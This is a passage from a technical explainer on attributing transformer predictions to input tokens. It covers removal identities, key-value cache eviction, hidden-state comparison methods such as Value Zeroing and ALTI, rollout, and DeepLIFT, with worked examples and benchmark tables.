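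The main test also excluded sinks from removal. When the researchers allowed it, removing tokens in order of attention took out the sinks first, and the models collapsed at once. They treat this as a failure of attention because it ranks tokens without meaning as important. But their comprehensiveness measure gives a ranking a higher score when removing its top tokens causes a steep collapse. Someone who wants to know which tokens a model depends on, meaningful or not, could reasonably count the collapse in attention's favour.

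### Removing a token by degrees

Removal doesn't have to be all or nothing. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, needed a smooth version for an algorithm that estimates many removals from few model runs. They give each token a masking level wⱼ between 0 and 1, and multiply its exponential by 1 − wⱼ wherever it appears in the softmax. With sⱼ for the match score of token j, the output of a head is

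o(w) = Σⱼ (1 − wⱼ) exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ (1 − wⱼ) exp(sⱼ)

The token is fully present at wⱼ = 0 and fully removed at wⱼ = 1. Applying the same mask with wⱼ = 1 in every head and layer is equivalent to the blocked attention described earlier. Unlike with AtMan's suppression, raising wⱼ always lowers the token's attention weight, as long as the head has another token to attend to.

A smooth mask has a gradient, which tells an analyst how fast the output begins to change as a token fades. If only token j fades, the formula reduces to

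o(wⱼ) = (o − wⱼaⱼvⱼ) / (1 − wⱼaⱼ)

and its derivative is

do/dwⱼ = aⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − wⱼaⱼ)²

At wⱼ = 0, where the token is still fully present, the gradient is aⱼ(o − vⱼ). The exact change from removing the token is aⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ), so the gradient has the right direction but is only 1 − aⱼ times as large. It is too small because each further step of masking shifts more of the total weight to the other tokens than the one before, and the gradient at wⱼ = 0 doesn't include this acceleration.

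In the three-token example, the gradients are −0.60, +0.24 and +0.36, against true changes of −1.20, +0.34 and +0.45. The gradient underestimates the first token's effect by half and the third's by a fifth. For a token with 1% of the attention, the error is 1%, so gradients are nearly exact for most tokens in a long text. They are least accurate for the few tokens that dominate a head, which are often the ones an analyst cares about.

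The error can also distort a ranking. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The two gradients are then equal in size and opposite in sign, whatever the values are, because slightly weakening one token has the same effect as slightly strengthening the other. But removing the first token changes the output nine times as much as removing the second.

Unlike exact changes, the gradients for separate tokens can be added to calculate a group's joint effect. Their sum is the numerator in the group formula of Zhang and colleagues, so dividing it by 1 − A gives the exact joint effect of any group in that head. For "superb" and "brilliant", each gradient is −0.08, so the sum is −0.16, and dividing by 0.2 gives −0.8.

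### Deciding what a language model can forget

The largest tests of the identity come from work on reducing memory use. A generative model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This key-value cache grows with the text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the weights of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, take up about 7 GB, but its cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 GB. Eviction methods save memory by permanently dropping some tokens from the cache. Older methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention, while newer ones compute how much each head's output would change without a given token and drop the tokens whose removal would change it least.

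Goel and colleagues added this score to existing methods, using the length of the change vector. They tested Llama 3.1-8B with a cache limited to about 2,000 tokens on LongBench, a set of question-answering, summarization and coding tasks with long inputs. The average score of H2O, which ranks tokens by accumulated attention, rose from 16.9 to 33.3. The score of SnapKV, a stronger method, rose only from 39.6 to 40.1. With the full cache, the model scored 49.2. The identity is exact only for the attention weights of one query. H2O adds up attention over many queries, so the change-vector score is a heuristic there.

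DropKV, the method of Zhang and colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison because it follows SnapKV in scoring tokens with the last eight queries of the prompt. The main difference is that it replaces attention with the removal identity. On RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text, both methods kept 5% of a 128,000-token cache:

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | DropKV |
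|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Value vectors therefore add useful information to attention weights, at least on these tasks. The gain was smaller on LongBench, about one point for Llama.

DropKV removes thousands of tokens but scores each one separately, so its scores ignore the effect of duplicates. Finding the best set to remove is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing tokens by separate scores gives an error within a constant factor of the smallest possible if the removed tokens have little attention and their difference vectors o − vⱼ point in broadly similar directions. Both conditions held in 73 to 89% of the cases they checked, depending on the model. The guarantee is loose, with a typical factor of 10 to 12. In cases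 small enough to search exhaustively, the median error was at most 1.16 times the smallest possible error.

Park and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Their method, ValueDiff, does not use attention weights and ranks tokens by how far their values are from the average value, as in mean pooling. They compared it with FastCAOTE, a version of Goel and colleagues' score that takes less compute and multiplies the same distance by aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ). On seven recent models with weak attention sinks, including the attention weights made the choice of tokens worse: ValueDiff kept 88 to 99% of the full cache's accuracy on RULER, and FastCAOTE kept 66 to 76%.

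This is consistent with the identity, which describes the effect of removing a token for a given query. An eviction method has to predict which tokens will matter for later queries, and Park and colleagues found that current attention predicts later attention poorly. Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with LORE-KV, which has the model write short trial continuations and scores tokens with the resulting queries. With room for 128 tokens, one trial continuation raised the average LongBench score from 35.9 to 39.8, and several raised it to 40.3. They attribute only a minor improvement to scoring removals rather than to choosing better queries.

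*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) also waits for queries from the answer. It takes the removal scores at the answer's first content token, skipping articles, punctuation and code syntax. It kept 95.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's full accuracy on RULER with a tenth of the memory. It also gives some heads more memory than others, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the identity.

All of these methods are meant to improve efficiency, so their success is only indirect evidence of how well they explain predictions. An analyst explaining a finished prediction already knows the queries and so avoids the main difficulty of eviction. But eviction mostly tests whether the lowest-ranked tokens are dispensable, and a method can pass that test while ranking the most important tokens badly. Eviction scores also discard the sign of the change, so they cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against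 it.

### From one head to a prediction

The identity gives a vector, and a long vector isn't necessarily important to the prediction. To find out what it does to the layer's output, an analyst multiplies each head's change by that head's block of the output matrix, W⁽ʰ⁾, and adds up the results:

change in the layer's attention output = Σₕ W⁽ʰ⁾(o₋ⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ − o⁽ʰ⁾)

Both LORE-KV and PeekKV apply this matrix but then measure the length of each head's change separately. These scores can overstate a token's effect because the changes in two heads may point in opposite directions and cancel out.

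To get a signed estimate of the effect on a class's logit, the analyst has to take the dot product of the layer's total change with the classifier's row for that class. If the row is (1, 0), a change of (0, 3) has no direct effect on the logit, while the much smaller change (0.2, 0) raises it by 0.2. The estimate leaves out the normalization and feed-forward steps that come after attention, which can alter the result even in the last layer.

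The identity also covers only one route by which a token can influence the prediction. BERT-base has 144 heads, each with its own change vector at every position. In the first layer, the formula is exact for all the other tokens if they keep their original positions, because their queries, keys and values don't yet depend on the removed token. From the second layer on, they do. The hidden state of "blend" may by then contain information about "clever", so removing "clever" from a head in layer six can leave part of its influence in place. This indirect influence builds up with depth. To include it, an analyst has to recompute the other tokens' hidden states, which takes most of the computation of a second run.

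## Comparing hidden states with and without a token

Running the whole encoder twice, once with a token and once without it, captures the token's indirect influence, which the removal identity omits. The analyst can then use the distance between the two final hidden states as an attribution score, even for a model without a classifier. Other methods make a similar comparison inside each layer and combine the results.

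### Two runs of the whole model

The simplest version is the omission score, from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). For the i-th word of a text S it is

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without i))

where h is the vector that represents the whole text. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a word scores zero if removing it leaves the direction of h unchanged. The score of "black" in "the black dog is running" compares that sentence's vector with the vector for "the dog is running". The paper used the last hidden state of a recurrent network. In BERT, the final hidden state at the CLS position has the same function.

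The recurrent network had two parts that processed the same photo captions, one to predict a vector describing the photograph and the other to predict the next word. In the photograph part, nouns had the highest scores, and removing "pizza" from a caption made the network retrieve a picture of salad-like dishes instead of a pizza. In the next-word part, the scores were more even, and words near the end of the caption tended to score higher. The same word's score can therefore vary greatly between vectors used for different purposes.

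Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, compared hidden states for every pair of words in BERT. To measure how much word j affects word i, they mask word i and record the hidden state at its position. They then mask word j as well and record the hidden state again:

impact of j on i = d(hᵢ with i masked, hᵢ with i and j masked)

Without the first mask, BERT could build the hidden state largely from word i itself. For d they tried the Euclidean distance and the drop in the probability of the correct word. The second option is a leave-one-out score for predicting the masked word. They used each set of scores to build grammatical trees and counted how many words had the correct parent in the tree:

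| Method | Short newspaper sentences | PUD treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| Change in probability | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Always choosing the next word as parent | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| Euclidean distance, BERT with random weights | 16.9% | 10.2% |

The distance recovers grammar better than the probability does, probably because a hidden state contains more than the likelihood of one word. For example, masking word j might change whether BERT's hidden state indicates a plural or a singular noun, while the correct word remains improbable either way. This extra information is useful for studying grammar but is a drawback for estimating leave-one-out scores, because the distance includes changes that don't affect the prediction.

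### Zeroing a value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* presents Value Zeroing, which works on one layer at a time. It sets token j's value vector to zero in all of the layer's heads and recomputes the layer's output at every position i. The score is the cosine distance between the original and new outputs at i. Unlike most earlier scores of this kind, it accounts for the feed-forward block.

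The attention weights stay the same, so each head's output changes by −aⱼvⱼ and becomes o − aⱼvⱼ. Removal would also divide this vector by 1 − aⱼ. For the three-token head of the previous section, the changes are as follows:

| Token | Weight | Value | Change with Value Zeroing | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 2 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| second | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |
| third | 0.2 | −1 | +0.20 | +0.45 |

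Zeroing a token's value and removing the token give head outputs that point in the same direction and differ only in length. If a layer consisted of one head and nothing else, the cosine distance would be the same for both. In a real layer the lengths matter, because each head has its own attention weight aⱼ on the token and the layer adds the heads' combined output to the residual. When an attention sink has 0.7 of a head's attention, zeroing its value leaves an output 30% as long as the output after removal, so that head has less influence on the sum.

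The researchers kept the attention weights fixed to study how information mixes under the original attention pattern. That is a sensible goal for studying a layer, but a leave-one-out score also includes the effects of the change in attention pattern when the token is removed.

### Comparing a token's share with the whole

ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, does not change the model's computation at all. It starts from a formula by Kobayashi and colleagues that splits the attention block's output yᵢ into one vector per token and a constant:

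yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + constant

Tᵢ(xⱼ) is what token j supplies to position i through all the heads, after the output matrix and the normalization. For j = i it also includes the residual. The split is exact because the attention weights and the normalization's standard deviation keep their actual values. Kobayashi and colleagues scored each token by the length of its vector. ALTI instead measures how close the vector is to the complete output:

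dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of a vector's absolute values, which gives the Manhattan distance. Suppose that three tokens supply the vectors below, which add up to (3, 1), and that the constant is zero:

| Token's vector | Distance to (3, 1) | ALTI score | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
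| (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Removing the second vector would change the output more than removing the third, but ALTI scores the second token zero because its vector points partly against the output. The distance dᵢⱼ is the size of the other tokens' combined contribution, so ALTI measures how nearly one token could produce the output alone. This is closer to sufficiency than to leave-one-out. The length of a token's own vector is closer to the effect of removing it.

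GlobEnc (Modarressi et al., 2022) uses these lengths and also accounts for the layer's second residual connection and normalization. Both ALTI and GlobEnc leave out the feed-forward computation.

Parola, Jahromi and colleagues compare final hidden states from a single run in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, which adapts SIDU, a method for explaining image classifiers, to BERT and RoBERTa. Their better version computes the cosine similarity between each token's final hidden state and the one at the CLS position. The first mask keeps only the most similar token, and each later mask adds more tokens until all are included. The model then runs on every masked text. A mask gets a high weight if the prediction it produces is close to the original one and unlike those from the other masks. A token's score is its weighted average over the highest-weighted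 masks.

Because the masks are nested, any mask that includes a token also includes every token more similar to CLS. The final ranking therefore follows the cosine similarities, apart from ties, and the extra model runs affect only the spacing of the scores. Similarity is also weak evidence of influence, because a token and CLS can be similar if both have received information from a third token.

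Parola and colleagues tested the method only against human annotations. With BERT on film reviews, the average score was 0.735 in passages that annotators marked as relevant and 0.341 elsewhere. SHAP separated the two much more clearly, with 0.583 and 0.030. A second version of SIDU, which groups tokens by their angle to CLS, scored 0.821 and 0.814, so it hardly distinguished the two.

The methods differ greatly in cost:

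| Method | What it compares | Distance | Model runs for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission score | The text's vector with and without a token | Cosine | n + 1 |
| Perturbed Masking | A masked word's hidden state with and without a second mask | Euclidean | n(n + 1) / 2 |
| Value Zeroing | A layer's output with and without a token's value | Cosine | About n + 1 |
| ALTI | A token's vector and the attention block's output | Manhattan | 1 |
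| SIDU for text | A token's final hidden state and that of CLS | Cosine | 1, plus 1 per mask |

The figure for Value Zeroing assumes that the analyst zeroes each token separately in every layer, which takes about as much computation as one full run per token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the method as computationally heavy for this reason. Value Zeroing saves almost no computation compared with exact leave-one-out, so the reason to prefer it has to be what it reveals about individual layers.

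### Multiplying the layers together

Value Zeroing, ALTI and GlobEnc produce a separate matrix of scores for each layer. To get scores for the input tokens, researchers usually combine the matrices with rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 for attention weights. Let Cₗ be the matrix for layer l, scaled so that each row sums to one. Row i then gives the share of each incoming hidden state in the layer's output at position i. The combined scores are

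R = C_L · … · C₂ · C₁

and the CLS row of R holds the attribution scores for a classifier. Suppose a model has two layers and its input is CLS, "clever" and "blend". These are the rows that matter:

| Output position | Share of CLS | Share of "clever" | Share of "blend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "clever" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "blend" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
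| Layer 2, CLS | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the second layer, CLS takes only 0.1 from the position of "clever". Rollout adds the contributions from all routes from the input word to CLS, giving 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.30. More than half of this total comes through "blend".

Rollout's multiplication treats a hidden state as a uniform mixture. If "blend" is 40% "clever" after the first layer, rollout counts 40% of anything a later layer takes from "blend" as "clever". But a head's value matrix can select some of the information in a hidden state and discard the rest. Because rollout uses positive shares, it also adds two routes with opposite effects when they should cancel.

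The original version of rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection have equal influence in every layer, so it replaces each attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. ALTI and GlobEnc avoid this assumption by measuring the residual's contribution. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) warn in *NormXLogit* that another problem, which they call vanishing attribution, can make rollout inaccurate.

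Better layer scores do improve the result. Ferrando and colleagues measured comprehensiveness for BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 |

ALTI also had the best sufficiency on both datasets. These are strong results for a method that needs one run, but they come from removing groups of tokens. ALTI did much worse when *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared it with scores for removing single tokens.

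### Three tests of Value Zeroing

For its evaluation, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) used sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the masked verb must be "do", not "does", because "pictures" is plural. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must have used such cue words. The dataset had 4,276 sentences, half of which were kept for testing.

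The first test measured how much of each method's total score fell on the cue word. Value Zeroing gave cue words more weight in every layer than the other context-mixing scores did. Raw attention did worse than random scores. ALTI and GlobEnc also did poorly, but this test scored each layer separately, without the rollout step that both methods normally include.

The second test used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the masked position's hidden state whether the cue is singular or plural. If a score is reliable, it should give cue words more weight in the layers where the probe does better. For the score that compares hidden states, the rank correlation across layers was 0.65 in the original BERT and 0.64 in the fine-tuned one. It was 0.52 and 0.56 for the lengths of weighted value vectors, and 0.10 and 0.08 for raw attention.

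Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient, had correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 on the same test. The researchers concluded that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers, but the negative correlations may have another explanation. A gradient at a given layer shows what the remaining layers still depend on, and those layers depend less on the cue word once the masked position contains the subject's grammatical number. The gradient score would then fall as the probe improved, even if both were correct.

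The third test is the most relevant to leave-one-out. The researchers blanked out each token in turn, recorded the drop in the probability of the correct form, and correlated these drops with each method's combined scores:

| Method | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Length of weighted value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
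| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Value Zeroing had the highest rank correlation, but 0.31 is weak for a method that takes as much computation as the leave-one-out scores it is meant to match. The test may be somewhat harsh, because when one word determines the answer, most of the others probably have leave-one-out scores close to zero, and their order is then largely noise.

Abbasi and colleagues repeated the cue-word test in 2025 with RoBERTa. Their method, NormXLogit, applies the model's output layer to each token's hidden state and multiplies the logit by the length of the token's input embedding. It gave cue words more weight than Value Zeroing, ALTI and GlobEnc did in almost every layer. But the logit for the word "plural" scored best, even though "plural" isn't one of the forms the model had to choose between. A cue word can apparently score well on this test because its hidden state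 contains grammatical number, whether or not the masked position uses that information. The test is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness for any of these methods.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tested how useful attribution scores from one translation model were for guiding the attention of another. For French to English, the second model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 27.0 without guidance. Combining the scores by addition raised this to 47.8 with Value Zeroing, 45.1 with attention and 37.6 with Integrated Gradients. Combining them by multiplication gave 55.8 with attention and 54.1 with Value Zeroing. Scores that help another model translate need not match the effects of removing a token, and raw attention's strong results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

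Researchers still use Value Zeroing to study the influence of broad parts of an input. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), for example, uses it to compare how much a speech-translation model relies on the audio, the transcript and the words it has already translated.

### Hidden states that already contain other tokens

Most of these comparisons treat the hidden state at a token's position as if it represented only that token. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden state was to every input token, then converted the results to each token's share of the total. Their 408 texts averaged 58 tokens.

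| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Zeroing the value vector of "clever" in layer twelve doesn't remove the information from that word that spread to CLS and other positions in earlier layers. Comparing final hidden states within one run, as in SIDU, has the same problem. The omission score avoids this problem because its second run never includes the word. Rollout is an attempt to account for the spread without a second run.

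Researchers disagree about how strong the mixing is. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the residual connection contributes far more than attention does, which suggests that BERT mostly preserves each token's vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual carries a hidden state that earlier layers have already mixed. Brunner and colleagues found that a learned linear map could identify the original token from 93% of final hidden states. These results are compatible, since a vector can remain recognizable while depending on many other tokens. The shares in the table measure sensitivity to small changes, so they don't show how much of a token's leave-one-out effect comes through each route.

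### What a distance leaves out

The distance between the hidden states with and without a token does not depend on the class being explained. Suppose a classifier uses the first coordinate of a two-dimensional hidden state as the logit for "positive". Removing "clever" changes the state by (−1, 0), and removing "dull" changes it by (1, 0). Both distances are 1, although "clever" is evidence for a positive review and "dull" is evidence against one.

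DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) illustrates how much the classifier can matter. It splits hidden states into one vector per input token and carries these vectors through all the layers, approximating the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't need rollout. When Abbasi and colleagues tested it on film-review sentences, its comprehensiveness was 0.574, compared with 0.423 for NormXLogit and 0.367 for Integrated Gradients.

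On a task that rates the similarity of two sentences, Abbasi and colleagues had no classifier to apply, so they scored tokens by the lengths of their final vectors. With this scoring, DecompX did slightly worse than ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with a vector's length being a poor substitute for its effect on the output.

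Distances also depend on which coordinates are large. Ferrando and colleagues cite several studies showing that a few dimensions of transformer hidden states have disproportionately large values. For example, the vectors (50, 1, 1) and (50, −1, 1) have a cosine distance of only 0.0008, but without the first coordinate it would be 1. Partly for this reason, two randomly chosen hidden states in these models often have a cosine similarity close to 1.

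Euclidean distance has a related problem because squaring each difference gives the largest ones more weight. If one large coordinate changes by 2 and thirty others change by 0.1 each, the large one accounts for 93% of the squared distance but only 40% of the Manhattan distance. This is one reason ALTI uses Manhattan distance. Cosine can still be useful, since Brunner and colleagues identified tokens from their hidden states more accurately with it than with Euclidean distance.

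### Passing the difference through the output layer

To fix both problems, an analyst can pass the final hidden states from the runs with and without the token through the classifier. Subtracting the resulting probabilities gives the exact leave-one-out score. When a classifier is available, measuring the distance between the hidden states instead discards information and requires just as many model runs. The output layer is more useful for methods that split the hidden state in a single run.

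Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, do this for generative models. They keep a separate vector for each input token from the embeddings to the last layer. Every layer applies its actual attention weights to each of these vectors, and normalization divides them by the actual standard deviation. For the activation function in the feed-forward block, they substitute its tangent line at the actual input. The logits then split exactly into one part per token and a remainder b that belongs to no token:

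z = Σₖ zₖ + b

To estimate the effect of token k, they subtract its part and apply the softmax again:

ΔLP = log₂ P(next word) − log₂ P(next word without k), where P without k comes from softmax(z − zₖ)

Suppose there are only two possible next words, with logits of 3 and 1, and a token contributes 2 to the first logit and 0.5 to the second. Subtracting these contributions leaves logits of 1 and 0.5. The probability of the first word falls from 0.88 to 0.62, and the token's score is the drop in log probability, 0.50 bits. The score can be positive or negative and depends on the predicted word. A hidden dimension with large values can dominate it only if that dimension also affects the logits.

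The split is exact, but subtracting a token's part only approximates the effect of removing the token. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If two tokens supply 3 and −2, the input and output are both 1. Subtracting the first token's 3 from the output gives −2, but the neuron would output zero if that token were absent. The method also keeps the attention weights fixed, so, like Value Zeroing, it leaves out the redistribution of attention.

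Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP with attention weights and gradient norms in a small language model, OPT-125M, and found only weak correlations. This shows that ΔLP measures something different from those two, but not that it is closer to leave-one-out. They also point out that ΔLP, unlike gradients of the log-probability, does not have to saturate when the model is nearly certain of the next word.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the hidden states in a similar way but handles the feed-forward block differently. It keeps each neuron's actual output and divides it among the tokens with a softmax over how well each token's vector matches the neuron. The shares add up to the whole output, so there is no remainder. But they are always positive, so in the example above the token that supplied −2 would receive a small positive share instead of a negative one.

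A token's DePass score is its contribution to the answer's logit. For the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", with the answer "Germany", "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" scores 3.48. These are raw logits, so unlike ΔLP they also include changes shared by the logits of all possible words.

Hong and colleagues tested the rankings on factual prompts and on sentences in which the model must identify which person receives an object. With Llama-2-13b, DePass had clearly better comprehensiveness than gradient and attention methods. Sufficiency was similar for all the methods, with attention slightly ahead.

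They also replaced the output layer with a classifier trained to recognize untruthful hidden states, and used DePass to find the input tokens responsible for them. Llama-2-7b answered 57.5% of factual prompts correctly on its own and 10.2% after the researchers added false information. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that checks each token's own hidden state. This supports the point about mixing, since a token's hidden state doesn't show where its content came from. On a second dataset, however, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models.

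These methods use a single run but still require a lot of computation, because each position needs a separate vector for every input token. Abbasi and colleagues found that DecompX took 0.39 seconds for a 40-token text and 2.36 seconds for a 512-token text, while NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds for both.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) instead carries the output layer's vector for the correct answer back through the layers to the input, then scores each token by the dot product of the result with the token's embedding. It has to propagate only one vector, rather than a separate one for every token. With Llama-3.1-8B, it had the highest overall faithfulness of the methods compared on factual prompts, reading comprehension and film reviews.

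## Spreading activation differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) compares a forward pass on the actual input with one on a reference input, such as a row of mask tokens. Because the reference replaces every token at once, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every token, regardless of the text's length. However, the method measures only the combined effect of replacing all the tokens, which it then divides among them.

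### How DeepLIFT divides a difference

The analyst chooses a reference input and runs the network on it. Every neuron (a single number computed inside the network) then has a reference activation x⁰ as well as its actual activation x, and Δx = x − x⁰ is the difference. For a target t, such as a class's logit, DeepLIFT gives each input xᵢ a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and requires that

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

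Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. If the logit for "positive" is 2.0 on a review and 0.3 on the reference, the contributions must add up to 1.7.

To carry contributions through many layers, the method uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It resembles a derivative, but covers the whole distance between the reference and the actual value instead of an infinitesimal step. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If x influences z through several neurons y, then

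m(x, z) = Σ_y m(x, y) · m(y, z)

The backward pass starts at the target with a multiplier of 1 and works towards the input, so it needs only a local rule for each kind of operation. At the input, it multiplies each embedding coordinate's difference from the reference by that coordinate's multiplier, then sums the products for each token.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of xᵢ to y is wᵢΔxᵢ and the multiplier is wᵢ. The constant b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and gets no credit.

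The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, y = f(x), and sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the method uses the ordinary derivative instead. For example, suppose a neuron outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and zero otherwise, and the reference input is zero. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, and Rescale assigns all 0.1 to x. Gradient × Input would assign 10.1 to x and −10 to the constant, although both scores are zero just below the threshold.

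RevealCancel is an alternative to Rescale for cases in which positive and negative inputs cancel. It splits Δx into its positive part Δx⁺ and its negative part Δx⁻, and measures the effect of the positive part both before and after adding the negative part:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the signs exchanged. Both are Shapley averages over the two possible orders of adding the positive and negative parts, applied inside a single neuron. Each part then has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

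### Saturation and the minimum

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the rules with two small networks. The first computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output y is 0 at the reference, where both inputs are 0, and 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input back to 0 leaves y at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. The gradients are also zero, because the max function is flat at this point.

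Rescale compares the two runs step by step. The sum inside the max function, 1 − i₁ − i₂, goes from 1 in the reference to −1, a difference of −2. The max function's output goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so its multiplier is (−1) / (−2) = 0.5. The multiplier from each input to the sum is −1, and the multiplier from the max function to y is also −1. Multiplying the three multipliers gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so each input gets 0.5 and the total is 1.

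The second network computes min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). When i₁ is 3, i₂ is 2 and both reference inputs are 0, the difference i₁ − i₂ is 1. It passes through the max function unchanged, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 3 directly and −3 through the max function, for a total of 0, and the second contributes 2. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output to the smaller input, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the minimum to zero.

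RevealCancel separately treats the 3 and the −2 that enter the max function. The positive part raises the function's output by 3 when added first and by 1 when added second, an average of 2. The negative part changes the output by 0 when added first and by −2 when added second, an average of −1. The first input's total is now 3 − 2 = 1, and the second's is also 1.

| Network and inputs | Total change | Leave-one-out | Gradient × Input | Rescale | RevealCancel |
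|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Minimum, 3 and 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither rule is always better. On handwritten digits, RevealCancel identified the pixels that separate one digit from another more reliably than Rescale did. In a simulated DNA task, the network had to detect two short patterns together, much like taking a minimum. Rescale and the gradient methods sometimes gave one pattern no credit, and RevealCancel corrected this. But using RevealCancel throughout the network added noise, apparently because it credited weak signals that the early layers would have filtered out. Using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the later one gave the best results.

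### A share is not a removal effect

In both networks, DeepLIFT's scores add up to the total change and the leave-one-out scores don't. Leave-one-out replaces one token and keeps the others, while DeepLIFT replaces all of them and divides the resulting change among them. A token's DeepLIFT score therefore does not predict the effect of removing that token alone. The Shapley values of "superb" and "brilliant" had the same limitation.

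Leave-one-out and activation-difference attribution give the same scores in simple cases. If the reference replaces only one token, that token receives the whole difference, which equals its leave-one-out score for the same replacement. If the tokens' effects add up, as in a linear model, each token's share of the difference also matches its leave-one-out score. The more the tokens duplicate or depend on one another, the more the two sets of scores can differ.

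### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise analysts to choose a reference input by asking what they want to measure differences against. For white digits on a black background, they used an all-black image. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black background in an image. Ordinary next-token models also lack a trained mask token, and Madsen and colleagues consider zero embeddings and padding poor substitutes. Activation differences from these references may partly measure the model's reaction to strange input.

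This reaction can be large. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces the answers of models that process text, images, audio and video, compared two ways of hiding a random text passage. Blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token. Replacing all the passage's embeddings with their average cut the probability of a typical answer token to less than a fifth, a drop of 1.70 nats. This happened whichever passage was hidden, so the replacement itself caused most of the drop. For audio and video, however, the two replacements gave similar results.

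Two references can produce different scores even when they have nearly the same output. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) extends DeepLIFT to an image classifier and compares a plain black reference with one in the average colour of the training images. The average logit difference to explain was 8.93 for black and 8.94 for the average colour, but the rank correlation between the resulting maps was only 0.11. A dark object hardly differs from a black reference, so its pixels have little difference to pass on.

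### Why attention is difficult

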